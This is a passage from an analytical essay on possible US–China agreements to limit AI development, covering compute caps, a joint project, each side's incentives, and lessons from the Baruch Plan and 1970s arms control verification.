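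Better methods would weaken the limit. If researchers cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after two years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes nine times as much compute today. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can develop a new method on paper. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

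A compute agreement could favour either side, depending on its terms. If both countries cut their compute in half, the United States would still have about 16 times as much as China, but an equal cap would remove that advantage. The MIRI draft applies the same training limit to everyone, so the United States would give up more. In exchange, it would no longer have to fear a Chinese surge, as long as inspectors could find smuggled chips and chips made secretly in Chinese factories.

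### A joint project

The most demanding option is for the two countries to build their most advanced AI together and ban work on it elsewhere. If this worked, neither country would have a rival to race. They would have to pool chips and researchers, and agree on who could use the results, who could stop the project, and what other countries would get.

China would gain more technically from a joint project, because it would learn American methods. The United States would gain control over the pace of development, but would give up its lead on the first day. Either country could cheat by keeping its best researchers at home or using what it learned in a secret project. Inspectors would still have to monitor compute in both countries, so the two governments would need to have most of the previous option in place before they could safely attempt this one. A joint project would also concentrate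 power over AI in a single organisation, and people in both countries would have to trust whoever ran it.

### What each side would want from a deal

The payoffs at the start of the section assume that the two countries have equal chances of winning. A confident leader sees the choice differently. If it thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and puts p at 10%, it scores a race between both countries at

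0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.71.

That is better than the 0.5 it would get from joint pacing, so even a perfectly enforced agreement would look like a loss. Trump's remarks in September fit this reasoning. A leading country in this position might still accept incident notices, which would require little of it. It would agree to slow down only if it became less sure of winning or more afraid of AI.

The trailing state values the same race at slightly below zero, so it should want a deal, but not one that keeps it behind. If it values such a freeze at 0.2 instead of 0.5, it would do better to break the agreement unless p was above 40%. Chinese officials already suspect Washington of wanting to hold their country down. The new American rule on renting chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries had both opposed, took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's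 head of policy, said in December that the United States was not trying to strangle China, but he also insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. If China took the lead, each government would probably adopt the other's arguments.

When the two countries are nearly level, both governments have more reason to negotiate, because neither can count on winning, but they also have less time to catch cheating. Suppose an agreement halves the speed of progress, and the trailing country secretly returns to full speed. It would need 12 months to erase a six-month lead, but only four to erase a two-month lead. Inspectors who took six months to detect the cheating would be too late to protect the two-month lead. A close race therefore requires faster and more intrusive inspections, and both governments would have to accept them when they were most afraid of giving something away.

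Either government may also put off a deal because it expects to be stronger later. American officials can hope that AI will speed up American research, while Chinese officials can wait for better domestic chips. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Xi's aim in the summits was to keep talking and drag things out. The two governments can't both be right about who will gain from waiting, but each may delay as long as it believes it will.

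### The Baruch Plan

Supporters of a large American lead often argue that it would get the United States better terms. The United States had an enormous advantage in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented its plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage uranium mines and all the plants that could make material for bombs, and its inspectors could enter any country. No great power could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

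Moscow proposed the opposite order, destroying the bombs first and setting up controls later. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own work and admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs and knew how to make more. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific. Soviet scientists started their first nuclear reactor on 25 December. Five days later, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Moscow.

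Stalin might have refused any plan. He had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he had good reasons to keep inspectors out of the Soviet Union. The failure therefore doesn't prove that more generous terms would have worked. But it counts against the idea that a large technical lead is enough to get a rival to sign, because the monopoly gave Stalin a reason to catch up and the terms would have required him to stop before he had.

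### Arms control in the 1970s

In June 1967, when the United States still had far more long-range missiles, President Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on missile defence. Kosygin refused. By the time formal talks began in November 1969, the Soviet Union had about as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two missile defence sites. They also agreed to freeze the number of their missile launchers for five years.

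This timing suggests that parity mattered more than strength, but strength also helped. In August 1969 the US Senate approved a missile defence system by a single vote, which gave American negotiators something to trade. Soviet leaders wanted to stop the system because they feared American technology was better. The strongest case for bargaining from strength came later. The United States put new medium-range missiles in Europe in 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their missiles of that type. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 also had a lot to do with that agreement. In both cases, the United States gave up weapons it had built or was building, whereas the Baruch Plan would have let it keep its weapons until the final stage.

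The 1972 freeze allowed the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States, which accepted this because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries added thousands over the next decade. A limit on the size of AI training runs could fail in the same way if developers put their effort into better methods or into running more copies of existing models.

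Verification was easier for missiles because satellites could count silos, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar in Siberia, which the Soviet government admitted six years later violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret weapons programme. A large AI data centre is as visible as a missile silo, but the work inside it is as easy to hide as the work in a biological laboratory.

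Control over advanced chips is the United States' nearest equivalent to the missile defence system of 1969. It could offer to sell China more of them in exchange for inspections of the data centres that use them. China might refuse, since Bessent says it has ordered few of the H200 chips it is already allowed to buy and is building its own. The offer will be worth less each year as Chinese chips improve. China could trade reliable supplies of rare earths. In November, supplies were still far below their earlier level.

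Both governments would probably want to exchange such concessions in small steps. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted by AsiaOne, says Beijing has learned not to deliver everything it promised at once. The incident channel would be a sensible place to start, because the presidents have already agreed to it and their officials only have to decide what counts as an incident.
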